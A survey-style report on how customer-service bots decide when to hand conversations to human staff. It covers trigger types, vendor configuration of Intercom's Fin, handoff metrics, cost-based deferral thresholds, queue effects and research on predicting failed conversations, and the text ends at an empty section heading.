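# When automated agents should hand conversations to human staff: the evidence on handoff triggers

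## How a conversation passes from a bot to a person

Companies, clinics and online platforms use software to respond first when people write or call for help. The word "bot" covers any such system, from a scripted phone menu to a chat assistant built on a language model. No bot can settle every case, so organisations write rules for passing a live conversation to a member of staff. This transfer is a handoff, or "escalation" in much of the industry, and the condition that starts it is a trigger.

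*Time to Transfer* (2020), an early research paper on the subject, described handoff as a task in which software constantly monitors the conversation, predicts where the bot will fail or the user will become upset, and transfers the user to keep the dialogue smooth. The paper gave two reasons for doing this well: more satisfied users and better use of staff time. Every handoff rule strikes some balance between these goals, because sending every doubtful case to a person may please more users but also occupies more staff.

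The practice began with telephone menus. Systems that played recorded prompts and responded to key presses existed in the 1970s but became cheap and common only in the 2000s. In the United States, a call handled by a person cost a company up to a dollar a minute, compared with less than 15 cents for a computer, according to ABC News' *To Vent Customer Service Frustrations, Press '1'* (2005). Callers looked for ways to get past the menus, often by pressing zero. Paul English, co-founder of the travel site Kayak, published a list of these methods. Udell (2016), in *customer service and human dignity*, recalls entries such as pressing 0 repeatedly for American Express and saying "operator" or "associate" on one Bank of America line. CBS News' *Don't Be A Phone Hostage* passed on English's advice to say "agent" or raise one's voice, so callers were already using two of today's triggers, asking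 for a person and showing anger, as tricks. A project called Get2Human rated phone systems against ten standards. The first on the list, as printed by Catholic Online, was that callers could dial 0 or say "operator" at any time.

### The five triggers

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a paper on checking whether software obeys written policies, includes an example conversation that shows how much depends on the choice of trigger. A customer writes that a blender ordered two weeks ago has not arrived and asks for a refund. The bot suggests the tracking link. The customer replies that the tracking page now shows the parcel as delivered and signed for, but that it never came, and asks again for a refund. The bot explains that this is now a disputed delivery and suggests asking the neighbours. The customer says they have asked everyone and still want the money. The bot logs a report and asks the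 customer to wait three to five business days.

One type of trigger fires when the customer asks for a person. The bot detects the request by matching phrases such as "talk to a person" or by classifying what the message means. This trigger would not fire for the blender customer, who never asks for a person. Vague messages are hard to interpret, since someone who types only "agent" may want a transfer or may be starting a question.

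Anger triggers rely on a model that scores or labels the customer's messages for frustration. When the model gives a score, the trigger fires if the score passes a threshold set by the company or its supplier. The blender customer is insistent but polite, so the third message might pass a low threshold but would not pass a high one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe a bot on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, with a monitoring algorithm of this kind. It flags doubts about the service as well as frustration.

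A bot can hand over a conversation when its own confidence is low. In the simplest version, it estimates the probability that its next answer is right, and the trigger fires when that probability falls below the threshold. The trigger is only as good as the bot's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If answers marked 90 percent sure are right only 60 percent of the time, the trigger will miss many wrong answers. Some bots use no explicit number. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support bot the team built at the company T-Tech. At the customer's latest message, the bot chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question, hand over, or end the interaction, and its judgment of its own limits is part of that choice. Taobao's monitoring algorithm has a separate technical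 trigger, which fires when an inquiry exceeds what the bot can do.

For the sensitive-topic trigger, a classifier assigns the conversation a topic, and the company keeps a list of topics that always go to a person, however well the bot is doing. If disputed deliveries were on that list, the blender customer would reach a person after the second message.

Repeated failures can be hard to count, as the blender case shows. Mazza and Levi's rule calls for a handoff once the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, whether in the same words, in new words or as a complaint that nothing has worked. A message that adds a new constraint, question or piece of information does not count. The customer in the blender case asks for the refund three times, but the second message changes the problem from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery. That leaves a count of two, so the bot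 was right to keep the conversation. An intermediate version of Mazza and Levi's checking program wrongly counted three.

Staff can also start a handoff themselves. Taobao's workers could watch the bot's chats on a dedicated screen and step in when they thought it necessary, often at early signs of frustration or technical difficulty.

Once a trigger fires, the bot can either transfer the user at once (an immediate handoff) or ask whether the user wants to talk to a person (an offered handoff). In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, a paper on Airbnb's support assistant, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these hard and soft escalation.

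A handoff takes more than a mention of human help. Mazza and Levi's method produced a program that judges whether the bot's last message is a handoff. It accepts a transfer to a live agent, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, a statement that a person will get in touch, or a link that opens a live chat with staff. It rejects a phone number, an email address and a general support page, because these leave the user to start again elsewhere. The ticket is the borderline case, because a person will deal with the matter but the live conversation is over. Bots can also say they are handing off a conversation without doing it. Airbnb's earlier assistant used one model both to make decisions and to write replies, and its errors included unsupported talk of a handoff. In the newer design that Zhao and colleagues describe, one model decides on handoffs and a smaller one, which cannot start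 a transfer, writes the reply.

### How Fin combines its triggers

The software company Intercom sells a bot called Fin to other businesses for their support channels. Perrott's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* describes three layers of control: built-in behaviour, rules based on data, and instructions in plain language.

The built-in behaviour covers requests, anger and repeated failure. Only a clear request for a person leads by default to an immediate handoff. Fin makes an offer when the customer

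- is upset, though Fin may first try to solve the problem;
- repeats the same thing across three turns;
- types "agent" or "support" without making the meaning clear;
- asks how to contact support;
- tries to get a person straight after Fin's introduction.

If something calls for a second offer directly after the first, Fin sends the customer straight to staff instead of making another offer. These defaults include no visible score for low confidence, but Intercom states in its pricing terms that Fin hands over when it cannot resolve a question. Fin has no built-in list of sensitive topics, so a company that wants one has to write it.

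Intercom's guides differ on how Fin should respond when a customer wants a person from the start. In Perrott's guide, Fin makes an offer. In Sher's *Use Fin AI Agent in Workflows*, Fin follows the handover path without trying to answer when the first message resembles "talk to a person". Companies can also switch on a setting that has Fin respond to such a request by asking for more details, which gives it another chance to solve the problem. Sher reports that this raised answer rates and customer satisfaction in Intercom's tests, but gives no figures.

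Data rules trigger a handoff when a conversation matches recorded facts, such as a sentiment label of "Negative", an issue type of "Bug", an order above a certain value or a customer marked as a VIP. Fin then skips the answer, posts a short notice and transfers the conversation. Since October 2026 these rules can also cover phone calls, but Intercom set older rules to chat and email only, so they miss matching phone calls unless the company extends them.

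Companies can write plain-language instructions for cases the data fields cannot cover, with up to 100 active at a time. One of Perrott's examples tells Fin to hand over at once when a customer uses words like "ridiculous" or "waste of time", and another does the same when a customer names a competitor. Instructions can also forbid a handoff altogether or weaken a trigger, for instance by having Fin offer a handoff when a customer requests one, instead of handing over immediately. In *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026), Intercom announced on 24 February that Fin now follows such prohibitions more reliably. Rules and instructions override the defaults, and Perrott lists no exception for a customer who has plainly asked for a person. A business could therefore use them to keep that customer with the bot, unless the customer has a legal right to a person.

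Perrott advises companies to write few, narrow instructions, because broad wording such as "escalate if the customer is upset" sends many more conversations to staff. Offering a handoff has a similar effect, because most customers accept even when Fin could have solved the problem. This suggests that offers prevent fewer unnecessary handoffs than one might expect, though the observation comes from a vendor, Intercom, which earns money when Fin resolves a case.

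Staff can also help without a handoff. With the "Ask for input" setting, Fin holds its reply and shows a teammate the draft and the information it needs, then sends the final answer itself. The company sets a threshold for how often this happens and decides whether Fin waits indefinitely or sends its original draft after a time limit.

### From the queue to the worker

Customers often have to wait after a handoff is triggered. A company using Fin sets up a workflow that decides where the conversation goes, and transfers follow office hours. The workflow may give the customer an expected reply time. It may also sort customers by what they pay, as in Sher's example, which sends paying customers to a teammate and the rest to the help pages. If the company has not set up a route to a person, Fin does not offer a handoff. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that workers handled about three chats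 at once on average, so a customer transferred from the bot usually has to share the worker's attention with others.

During a handoff, the bot and the worker can both end up replying to the customer. Assigning a Fin conversation to a teammate does not stop Fin from replying, and neither does adding an internal note. Fin stops when it hands over the conversation or when a teammate sends a reply the customer can see. Sher warns against workflows that restart Fin on every customer message, because Fin then keeps interrupting after a person has taken over.

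According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, when software connects to Fin directly, Fin by default summarises the exchange, opens a new conversation in the team's inbox with the summary as an internal note, and closes the old one. Other products pass on more of the original. Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history with relevant variables, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reviewed all three products and found evidence that they transfer context, but no evidence that workers understand it before replying.

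A worker can be responsible for a conversation from the start or become responsible when the bot hands it over. Taobao assigned a worker to each of the bot's chats from the start, and that worker remained responsible for completing the service even while the bot was replying. A worker on a Fin team may first learn of a conversation when it arrives in the inbox.

### Measuring handoffs

A handoff rule can fail by leaving a conversation with the bot when it needed a person (a missed handoff) or by passing a person a conversation the bot could have handled (a needless handoff). Both errors occurred when Mazza and Levi applied their rule of three repeated requests to a test set of 286 conversations.

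| | Bot handed over | Bot kept the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff warranted | 74 | 69 (missed) |
| Handoff not warranted | 70 (needless) | 73 |

Precision is the share of handoffs that were warranted, here 74 of 144, or 51 percent. Recall is the share of warranted handoffs that took place, here 74 of 143, or 52 percent. Mazza and Levi assembled these conversations to test checking software, so the figures show how the calculation works and do not measure a real bot. A more sensitive trigger usually raises recall and lowers precision.

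To fill in such a table, someone has to judge every conversation, including those that no employee saw. A needless handoff is easier to catch because it reaches an employee, who may notice the mistake. Companies can more easily count what their systems already record, especially the containment rate, which is the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. That rate goes up whenever a bot fails to hand off a conversation that it should have.

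Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution, which includes any case where the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A contained conversation can therefore count as resolved even if the customer gave up in frustration. Handoffs triggered by Fin's default settings are free, but Intercom charges for those a company has scripted as the end of a procedure. Its documents conflict on whether a conversation counts as resolved when the customer asks for a person, receives a request for details and doesn't reply. Sher writes that this conversation goes to the team and does not count as a resolution. Under a passage in the pricing terms about teammates joining a conversation, it does count, and Intercom charges for it.

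Repeat contact, when a user returns with the same problem within a set period, is a partial check on whether the problem was resolved. Intercom cancels a charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help. T-Tech tracks repeat contact separately from containment because, as Stoianov and colleagues note, closing a conversation does not necessarily resolve it. When T-Tech tested its new bot against its older scripted one, containment rose from 63.3 to 80.8 percent and repeat contact fell.

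| Repeat contact within | Scripted bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

That is good evidence that the extra containment did not come from turning people away. But the result depends heavily on the length of the period, since the new bot's rate nearly doubles between the first day and the fifth. Repeat contact is also common with human staff. On Taobao, 43 percent of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and human workers handled the great majority of those chats from start to finish. A bot's figure should therefore be compared with a human baseline for similar problems. Even then, it leaves out customers who gave up and never came back.

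## When handing over is worth its cost: the decision rules

Missed and needless handoffs rarely cost the same. A needless handoff takes some minutes of a worker's time, while a missed one may lead to a wrong refund, a complaint or a lost customer. Once a company estimates both costs, it can work out how confident a bot should be before it answers alone.

### A threshold from two costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the rule in its plainest form. Let c_l be the cost of a person's labour on one case and c_w the cost of a wrong automated answer, with c_w the larger of the two. A right answer costs nothing. If the bot's answer has probability p of being right, keeping the conversation costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, and handing it over costs c_l. Handing over is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

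p < 1 − c_l/c_w

Suppose a worker's time costs 6 and a wrong answer costs 24. The threshold is then a 75 percent chance of being right. An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right costs 2.4 on average, which is less than the worker's time, so the bot should give it. At 60 percent the average cost rises to 9.6, so the bot should hand over to a person. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 60 and 240 would give the same threshold.

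This is the reasoning behind the low-confidence trigger, and it also helps explain some of the others. If a wrong answer about a medicine cost 600, the threshold would be 99 percent, and a company might as well put the topic on a list that always goes to a person. Repeated failure is evidence that p is lower than the bot first estimated. Anger can be a sign that an answer was wrong, and also that the customer is close to leaving, which raises c_w. A request for a person fits least well, because the customer's wish may matter even when the bot would have been right, and the formula has no term for it.

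The rule works only if p is accurate. If a bot rates its answer at 85 percent when such answers are right 70 percent of the time, it keeps the conversation at an expected cost of 0.30 × 24 = 7.2, when a person would have cost 6. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias has the same effect as a misplaced threshold. A bot whose ratings are 15 points too high in effect uses a threshold of 60 percent instead of 75. This adds cost only when the true chance of a right answer is between 60 and 75 percent, and the added cost is highest at 60 percent, where it reaches 3.6 per conversation. Rating an answer at 95 percent when its true chance is 80 adds no cost, because the bot should keep that conversation anyway. Ratings 15 points too low raise the effective threshold to 90 percent and cause needless handoffs, which also waste up to 3.6 each. A company therefore learns more from checking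 calibration near its threshold than from an average over all conversations.

The proof assumes that both costs are known and fixed, and that the person's choice is correct by definition. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also test only tasks with two possible answers. Few support conversations are that simple. Language models left to their own judgment also do not reliably settle near the right threshold, as tests described later in this report show.

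### When the person can also be wrong

In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input, which reduces errors but increases rejections. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the approach that followed: if an error costs 1 and declining always costs c, the system should predict only when it is at least 1 − c confident. Dividing the costs in the example by 24 gives c = 0.25 and the same threshold of 75 percent.

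Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. A support bot could similarly use a higher confidence threshold for refunds than for passwords if it overestimates its accuracy more on refunds.

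Chow's rule also applies the same penalty for rejection whoever picks up the case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the expected loss of the person who decides next, and called the method learning to defer. In its example, a model that detects skin cancer does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under a rejection rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that the two methods are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who is never wrong. In its experiments, which used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even with simulated decision-makers who were biased or inconsistent.

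Mozannar and Sontag state that when only errors count, the ideal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general cost, with a weight on the expert's errors plus a fixed fee for asking. In the running example, handing over to a worker who is right 90 percent of the time costs 6 + 0.10 × 24 = 8.4, which lowers the threshold from 75 to 65 percent. A company that treats its staff as infallible will therefore hand over too many conversations. The overconfident bot, with a true chance of 70 percent, was correct to keep the conversation after all, since the expected cost of keeping it was 7.2.

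Estimating the bot's and the worker's chances of success separately and then comparing them can lead to poor handoff decisions when the model is limited. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a toy example in which a simple model can separate the classes only with a straight line. The data contain a large group that the expert classifies perfectly and a smaller group whose classes a straight line can separate. A model trained by itself is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. With a flexible enough model and enough data, separate estimates would work.

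Joint training needs both the right answer and the worker's decision for each past case. Companies usually have a worker's decision only for conversations that reached a worker, so the training data leave out those the bot handled alone.

### Gatekeepers and specialists

Operations researchers began studying this problem in clinics and call centres. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses a customer's problem and either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to succeed as the problem gets more complex. Shumsky and Pinker find the referral rate that is best for the firm, given the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist.

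They then consider the case where only the gatekeeper knows how hard each problem is and how good the gatekeeper is at solving it. In that case, a bonus based on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and the firm may also need to reward the number of customers served. A company that pays a bot's vendor for each resolved conversation faces a similar difficulty if it cannot tell which conversations the bot should have passed on.

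A gatekeeper also adds a stage to the service. *Staffing and routing in a two-tier call centre* (Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky, 2005) compares the combined cost of staffing and waiting in a two-tier system with that in a system that has only experts. When waiting costs are high, the experts-only system costs less unless the gatekeepers are highly skilled. The comparison leaves out customers' dislike of going through two stages at all, which laboratory experiments have since measured.

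Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, bring the model closer to a support conversation. Their gatekeeper is a live agent with an ordered list of possible solutions, each with its own duration and chance of success. After each failure, the agent can try the next solution, stay with the customer until an expert takes over (a warm transfer) or send the customer to the expert's queue (a cold transfer). A warm transfer takes more of the agent's time and less of the expert's than a cold one.

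Dada and colleagues tested a simple policy that transfers the customer after a set number of failures, with the number depending on how busy the system is. The best policy could in principle be more complicated, with a different action after each failure and at each level of congestion. But in 1.2 million random cases for each list length from three to six solutions, the simple policy was optimal more than 95 percent of the time, and the average loss was at most 0.006 percent. This is good theoretical support for a trigger that counts failures, as long as the system can recognise them, which can be hard, as the blender conversation showed.

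The policy becomes even simpler when Dada and colleagues replace the gatekeeper with a chatbot. The bot's time costs almost nothing, so it tries every solution it has and then makes a cold transfer. The customer's time matters in this model only when customers choose between the bot and a live agent, so the bot does not stop early for someone who is losing patience. The model also rules out warm transfers by bots, but this assumption is becoming outdated as products such as Fin pass a summary to the worker.

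### What a queue does to the threshold

In the basic rule a worker costs the same at all hours. In practice a handoff at a busy time also delays everyone who is waiting. Suppose each waiting conversation adds 1.5 to the cost of another handoff:

| Conversations waiting | Cost of a handoff | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 12 | 50% |

When a bot's answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the bot should hand the conversation to a person if the queue is empty but keep it if two conversations are waiting. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) formally derives this kind of rule, in which the bot hands over when the expected cost of automation exceeds the worker's fee plus a "shadow price", the cost that one more conversation imposes on the rest of the system. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves, for its own model of a limited queue, that the cost of another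 handoff never falls as the queue grows. The bot therefore hands over only while the queue is shorter than a cutoff that depends on its confidence.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that people's work can be balanced over a month without being balanced each day. A threshold based on the average cost of staff will send them too many conversations on a busy morning and too few on a quiet one.

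A gatekeeper has reason to hand over fewer cases when the specialists' queue is long, and more when the gatekeeper's own queue is long. *Gatekeepers at Work* (2016), a study of a maternity hospital, found that midwives referred more of the complex cases to specialists when each midwife had more patients. A bot can talk to almost any number of people at once, so for bots only the specialists' queue matters much.

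Some customers are better off with the bot when the queue is long. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) simulates a support desk where some users benefit greatly from talking to a person if the wait is short, but do worse than they would with immediate AI help if it is long. The best policy sends users with less to gain to the AI channel, which keeps the human queue short for the others. The simulation shows how to route users given these gains and losses, but it assumes their size rather than measuring it.

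If a company using a moving threshold cuts its staff, queues grow, the threshold falls and the rule leaves more doubtful answers with the bot. Each decision may be the best one available at that moment while the service as a whole gets worse. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) partly avoids this by treating automation and human capacity as one problem. In its model, every task goes to a chatbot first, and the tasks it fails to resolve join queues for a human agent. The manager decides how much to spend on the chatbot for each task and which queue the agent serves next.

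In the model, no handoff rule can keep the queue under control if the bot, even at full effort, leaves more tasks than the human agent can finish. Suppose one task arrives per minute and the agent finishes one every two minutes on average. If the bot at full effort resolves 60 percent of tasks, the rest take up 80 percent of the agent's time and the queue stays under control. If it resolves only 40 percent, the rest require 120 percent of the agent's time and the backlog grows without limit. Montanari and colleagues designed a policy that learns the success rates as it goes and proved that its average extra cost per task shrinks towards zero over time, but they tested it only on synthetic cases. They also assume that every failure by the bot is visible and reaches the human queue, so their model contains no missed handoffs.

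### Handing over now or later

The rules based on confidence treat a handoff as a single decision, but in a real conversation the bot can decide again after each message, and another question may show whether it can cope. Suppose again that the queue is empty and the worker is never wrong, and that the bot has a 70 percent chance of success. Under the basic rule, the bot hands over at a cost of 6. It could instead ask a clarifying question, which costs 0.5 and will move its chance to either 95 or 45 percent, with equal odds. At 95 percent the bot answers at an expected cost of 1.2, and at 45 percent it hands over for 6. The average cost, including the question, is 4.1, so the bot should ask first. Its average chance of success is still 70 percent, but asking lowers the expected cost because the bot can act differently in the two cases.

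Choosing between acting now and waiting for more evidence is an optimal-stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies this idea to a small language model that can pass a task to a larger one partway through its answer. At each step, software reads a signal from the small model, such as how widely it spreads probability over the possible next words. The software then uses Bayes' rule to update the estimated chance that the answer will be correct, based on how common that signal was in past correct and incorrect answers. If the estimate is 60 percent, a signal twice as common in correct answers as in incorrect ones raises it to 75 percent, while a signal twice as common in incorrect answers lowers it to 43 percent.

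Shaikh first derives a short-sighted rule, which compares handing over now with finishing the answer alone. Its threshold is

q − γ/L + (cost of the remaining steps)/L

where q is the larger model's chance of being right, γ the cost of handing over and L the cost of a wrong answer. At the last step, with a larger model that is never wrong, this is the basic rule again. The full rule also counts the value of being able to decide later. Shaikh proves that it too has a threshold at each step, though the threshold may rise or fall along the way.

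In a simulation of answers with 40 steps, the short-sighted rule handed over 62 percent of tasks at the first step and reached 93.4 percent accuracy. Under the full rule, the threshold stayed below 10 percent until the last step, when it jumped to 75 percent. The full rule reached 96.0 percent accuracy at a lower cost.

Shaikh's main result limits the cost of poor calibration. At the short-sighted threshold, the average cost of acting on estimated instead of true probabilities is at most the error cost, L, times the average gap between them. With an error cost of 24 and a gap of 15 points, the limit is 3.6, matching the worst case in the earlier example. Confident errors do the most damage. When Shaikh gave 30 percent of the failing tasks signals typical of success, accuracy under a Bayesian rule fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent. Because the bad answers looked good, the share of tasks handed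 over also fell, from 47 to 37 percent.

Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulation supports this for confident errors, but the bound does not prove it in general, and the gap between the short-sighted and full rules shows that the choice of rule also matters. Calibration alone is also not enough. A bot that puts its chance of being right at 75 percent in every conversation, and is right in three out of four, is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates cannot show which conversations need a person. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which also penalises estimates that fail to distinguish between cases.

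The theory assumes that the signals are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed, which Shaikh accepts is false for real text. It also assumes that the larger model is equally reliable on every task. This second assumption failed in Shaikh's test on 257 programming problems, where the larger model could not solve 43 of the 97 problems that the smaller one had failed. Human staff may likewise do worse on the cases they get from a bot than on their cases overall.

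For customer service, the most doubtful assumption is that a handoff costs the same early or late. In the example with the clarifying question, waiting stops being worthwhile if the delay raises the cost of a handoff from 6 to more than 9.8. Delay probably raises the cost, because Wang and colleagues found that workers on Taobao who stepped in on their own initiative after the bot had failed could resolve the problem but only partly repair the customer's mood.

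## Predicting the need for a person from recorded conversations

The decision rules depend on an estimate of how likely the bot is to fail, which researchers usually get from recorded conversations. They label past conversations, or single messages in them, according to whether a person should have stepped in. They then train a model on some of the conversations, ideally showing it only the turns before the point of prediction, and check its predictions against the labels on the rest. This is done offline, so the predictions don't affect customers.

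### AT&T's "How May I Help You" calls

AT&T tested a phone system that greeted customers with an open question, "How may I help you?", and tried to match the reply to one of 14 tasks, such as credit for a misdialled number. A member of staff monitored each call and could take over. Walker, Langkilde and colleagues (2000), in *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System*, used 4,774 of these calls to train a model to predict which calls would be problematic. They classed 36 percent of the calls as problematic because the caller hung up, the staff member took over or the system carried out the wrong task.

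The predictor was a set of if-then rules that a learning program derived from the phone system's logs. One rule predicted trouble when the caller's first reply lasted more than about seven seconds and the system's best guess at the task was not far ahead of its second-best.

| What the predictor could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always predict success) | 64.0% |
| First exchange | 72.3% |
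| First two exchanges | 79.9% |
| Whole call | 87.0% |

The whole-call figure is an upper limit, and a prediction that uses the whole call comes too late to help the caller. Two exchanges gave about two-thirds of the possible improvement, but they were a large part of most calls, since 97 percent of calls had five or fewer.

*Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2002), a follow-up on 4,692 calls, also reported precision and recall. After one exchange, the predictor identified 32 percent of the problematic calls, and 57 percent of its warnings were correct. After two, it identified 50 percent, and 80 percent of its warnings were correct. Waiting for one more exchange made the warnings much more reliable, a benefit that Shaikh's stopping rule is meant to balance against the drawbacks of delay.

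The predictor did worst on calls where the system completed the wrong task. It flagged only 31 percent of these calls, compared with 64 percent of the hang-ups and 59 percent of the staff takeovers. In one, a caller asked about the size of a bill. The system misclassified the question as a request to charge a call to another number, collected the details and placed the call without logging a failure.

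When the researchers retrained the predictor on equal numbers of successes and silent failures, it caught 79 percent of the silent failures. They concluded that silent failures are not inherently harder to predict. But the retrained predictor also flagged 39 percent of successful calls, up from 6 percent. At these rates, it would have caught 85 of the 108 silent failures in the original test set and flagged 226 of the 582 successful calls.

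Much of the remaining error came from misunderstandings that the system did not notice. Accuracy after two exchanges rose from 78 to 86 percent when the predictor could also use human judgments of whether the system had understood each reply.

### Finding the handoff point in Taobao chats

*Time to Transfer* looked for the individual messages at which a handoff was due. It used 3,500 chats about clothing and 4,000 about makeup between Taobao customers and a sales bot, averaging about ten messages each. Five experts marked every customer and bot message as "transferable" or "normal". A message was transferable if the customer asked for a person, expressed negative emotion or received an unsatisfactory answer. The experts could also mark messages that repeated earlier ones.

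The model turns each message into a list of numbers representing its words, their order and grammar, with extra weight on rare words, which are often harder to understand. It adds a score for emotion and compares the message with every earlier one to detect a customer repeating a question or a bot repeating an answer. Finally, a network that processes the messages in order estimates, for each one, the probability that the conversation should be handed to a person at that point.

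The study measured success mainly by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Removing parts of the model showed which signals mattered.

| Version | F1, clothing | F1, makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| Full model | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Without emotion score | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Without comparison to earlier messages | 63.7 | 63.8 |

Repetition mattered more than emotion in both sets of chats. This favours triggers based on repeated failure over those based on anger, at least for text. However, the emotion score came from a general-purpose tool, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

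F1 treats a handoff one message early as a complete error, so the researchers also devised a score that credits near misses. If a predicted handoff is d messages away from the nearest labelled one, it earns

exp(−d² / 2T²)

where T is the tolerance. A prediction one message off earns 0.61 when T is 1, 0.88 when T is 2 and 0.95 when T is 3. A further setting can penalise late handoffs more than early ones. With that setting at 0.5 and T at 1, a handoff one message early earns 0.72 and one that is a message late earns 0.37. The main results leave it at zero, so early and late count the same.

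The score averages over the handoffs a model predicts, so labelled handoffs that the model misses do not lower it. In one of the paper's examples, a customer struggles to understand a "buy two, get one free" offer. The experts mark messages 7, 9 and 12 as transferable, and in message 12 the customer asks whether any human is there. The new model flags messages 7, 9, 10 and 12 and scores 0.90 with T at 1. A rule that flagged only explicit requests for a human would flag just message 12 and score a perfect 1, although the customer would have spent five more messages with a failing bot.

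*A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a single model trained to predict both handoff points and the customer's final rating. Its estimates of the customer's satisfaction at each message help it predict handoffs, and signs that a handoff is due, especially later ones, help it predict the rating. The model estimates satisfaction from the customer's messages alone, because the bot's polite wording would mislead it.

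On 10,000 clothing chats and 3,540 makeup chats, the joint model's F1 scores for predicting handoffs were 69.2 and 65.9, compared with 66.7 and 61.1 for the *Time to Transfer* model. When the tasks could not share information, the joint model's scores fell to 65.6 and 62.0. The full model also predicted the rating, in three grades, correctly about 80 percent of the time. Always predicting the middle grade would have been right 64 percent of the time in the clothing chats.

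Chats with later handoff points tended to have lower ratings, but this correlation is not evidence that earlier handoffs would have raised them. Negative emotion was one of the criteria for marking a handoff point, and a customer who is angry near the end of a chat is likely to leave a poor rating whatever caused the anger.

In *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022) modified the joint model to take more account of the customer's mood and of wasted staff time. Near-miss scores improved, but F1 was 67.9 for clothing and 64.8 for makeup, both below the figures Liu and colleagues had published for the unmodified model. When Zhong and colleagues reran the unmodified model, it scored only 67.1 and 63.5, so differences between runs can be larger than the reported gains.

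They measured wasted staff time as the share of a model's errors that were needless handoffs. On the original clothing chats, their changes to the *Time to Transfer* model cut this share from 59 to 53 percent. But the share can fall without saving staff any work, because missing more of the necessary handoffs also lowers it. A model with 59 needless and 41 missed handoffs would drop from 59 to about 54 percent if it missed ten more.

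### Counting repeated failures

A bot can easily count how often it has replied "I don't understand". *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017) tested how well such replies predict that a chat needs a person. The IBM researchers sampled 1,100 chats from one company's sales bot and 200 from another company's technical-support bot. Four experts read each chat and marked those so bad that they would want a person to step in. At least three of the four marked 95 of the sales chats (8.6 percent) and 16 of the support chats (8 percent).

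A simple rule flagged any chat in which the bot said it was "not trained" to answer or the customer asked for a person. It caught 54 percent of the bad sales chats, and 28 percent of its flags were right. The researchers then trained a model that also used signs such as rephrased questions, repeated answers, negative emotion and combinations of these, for instance an upset customer receiving a "not trained" reply. It caught 79 percent, and 47 percent of its flags were right.

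They examined 26 bad chats that only this model had caught. In none of them did the user rephrase a request because of a "not trained" reply. The bot had misread the request or given an unhelpful answer, then continued without acknowledging a problem. Counting only the failures a bot admits would miss these chats, for the same reason that AT&T's predictor missed most wrong-task calls.

The model using the broader signals also worked better on chats from a different business. Without retraining, it flagged 32 support chats, including 13 of the 16 bad ones (81 percent). The simple rule caught 12 percent of the bad chats, and a model based only on the words of the sales chats caught 6 percent. With only 16 bad chats, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. All three methods judged finished chats, so the results show which signs go with a bad conversation but not how early they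 appear.

Newer systems can recognise more kinds of failure. *TRACE* (2026) instructs a language model to find signs of dissatisfaction in conversations with an AI. These signs include customers repeating requests or giving up, and the paper distinguishes customers who correct a wrong answer from those who redirect a bot that misunderstood them. Software errors have their own category, which excludes cases where a tool works but returns wrong information.

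It is less clear how many failures should trigger a handoff. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service bot that counts clarifying questions and requests for a person across turns. The bot resets the counts when the subject changes, so that two unrelated misunderstandings don't add up to a handoff. The paper presents the thresholds as settings chosen for the service and does not test them, so it offers no evidence for choosing three failures over two.

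### Detecting frustration in a working phone system

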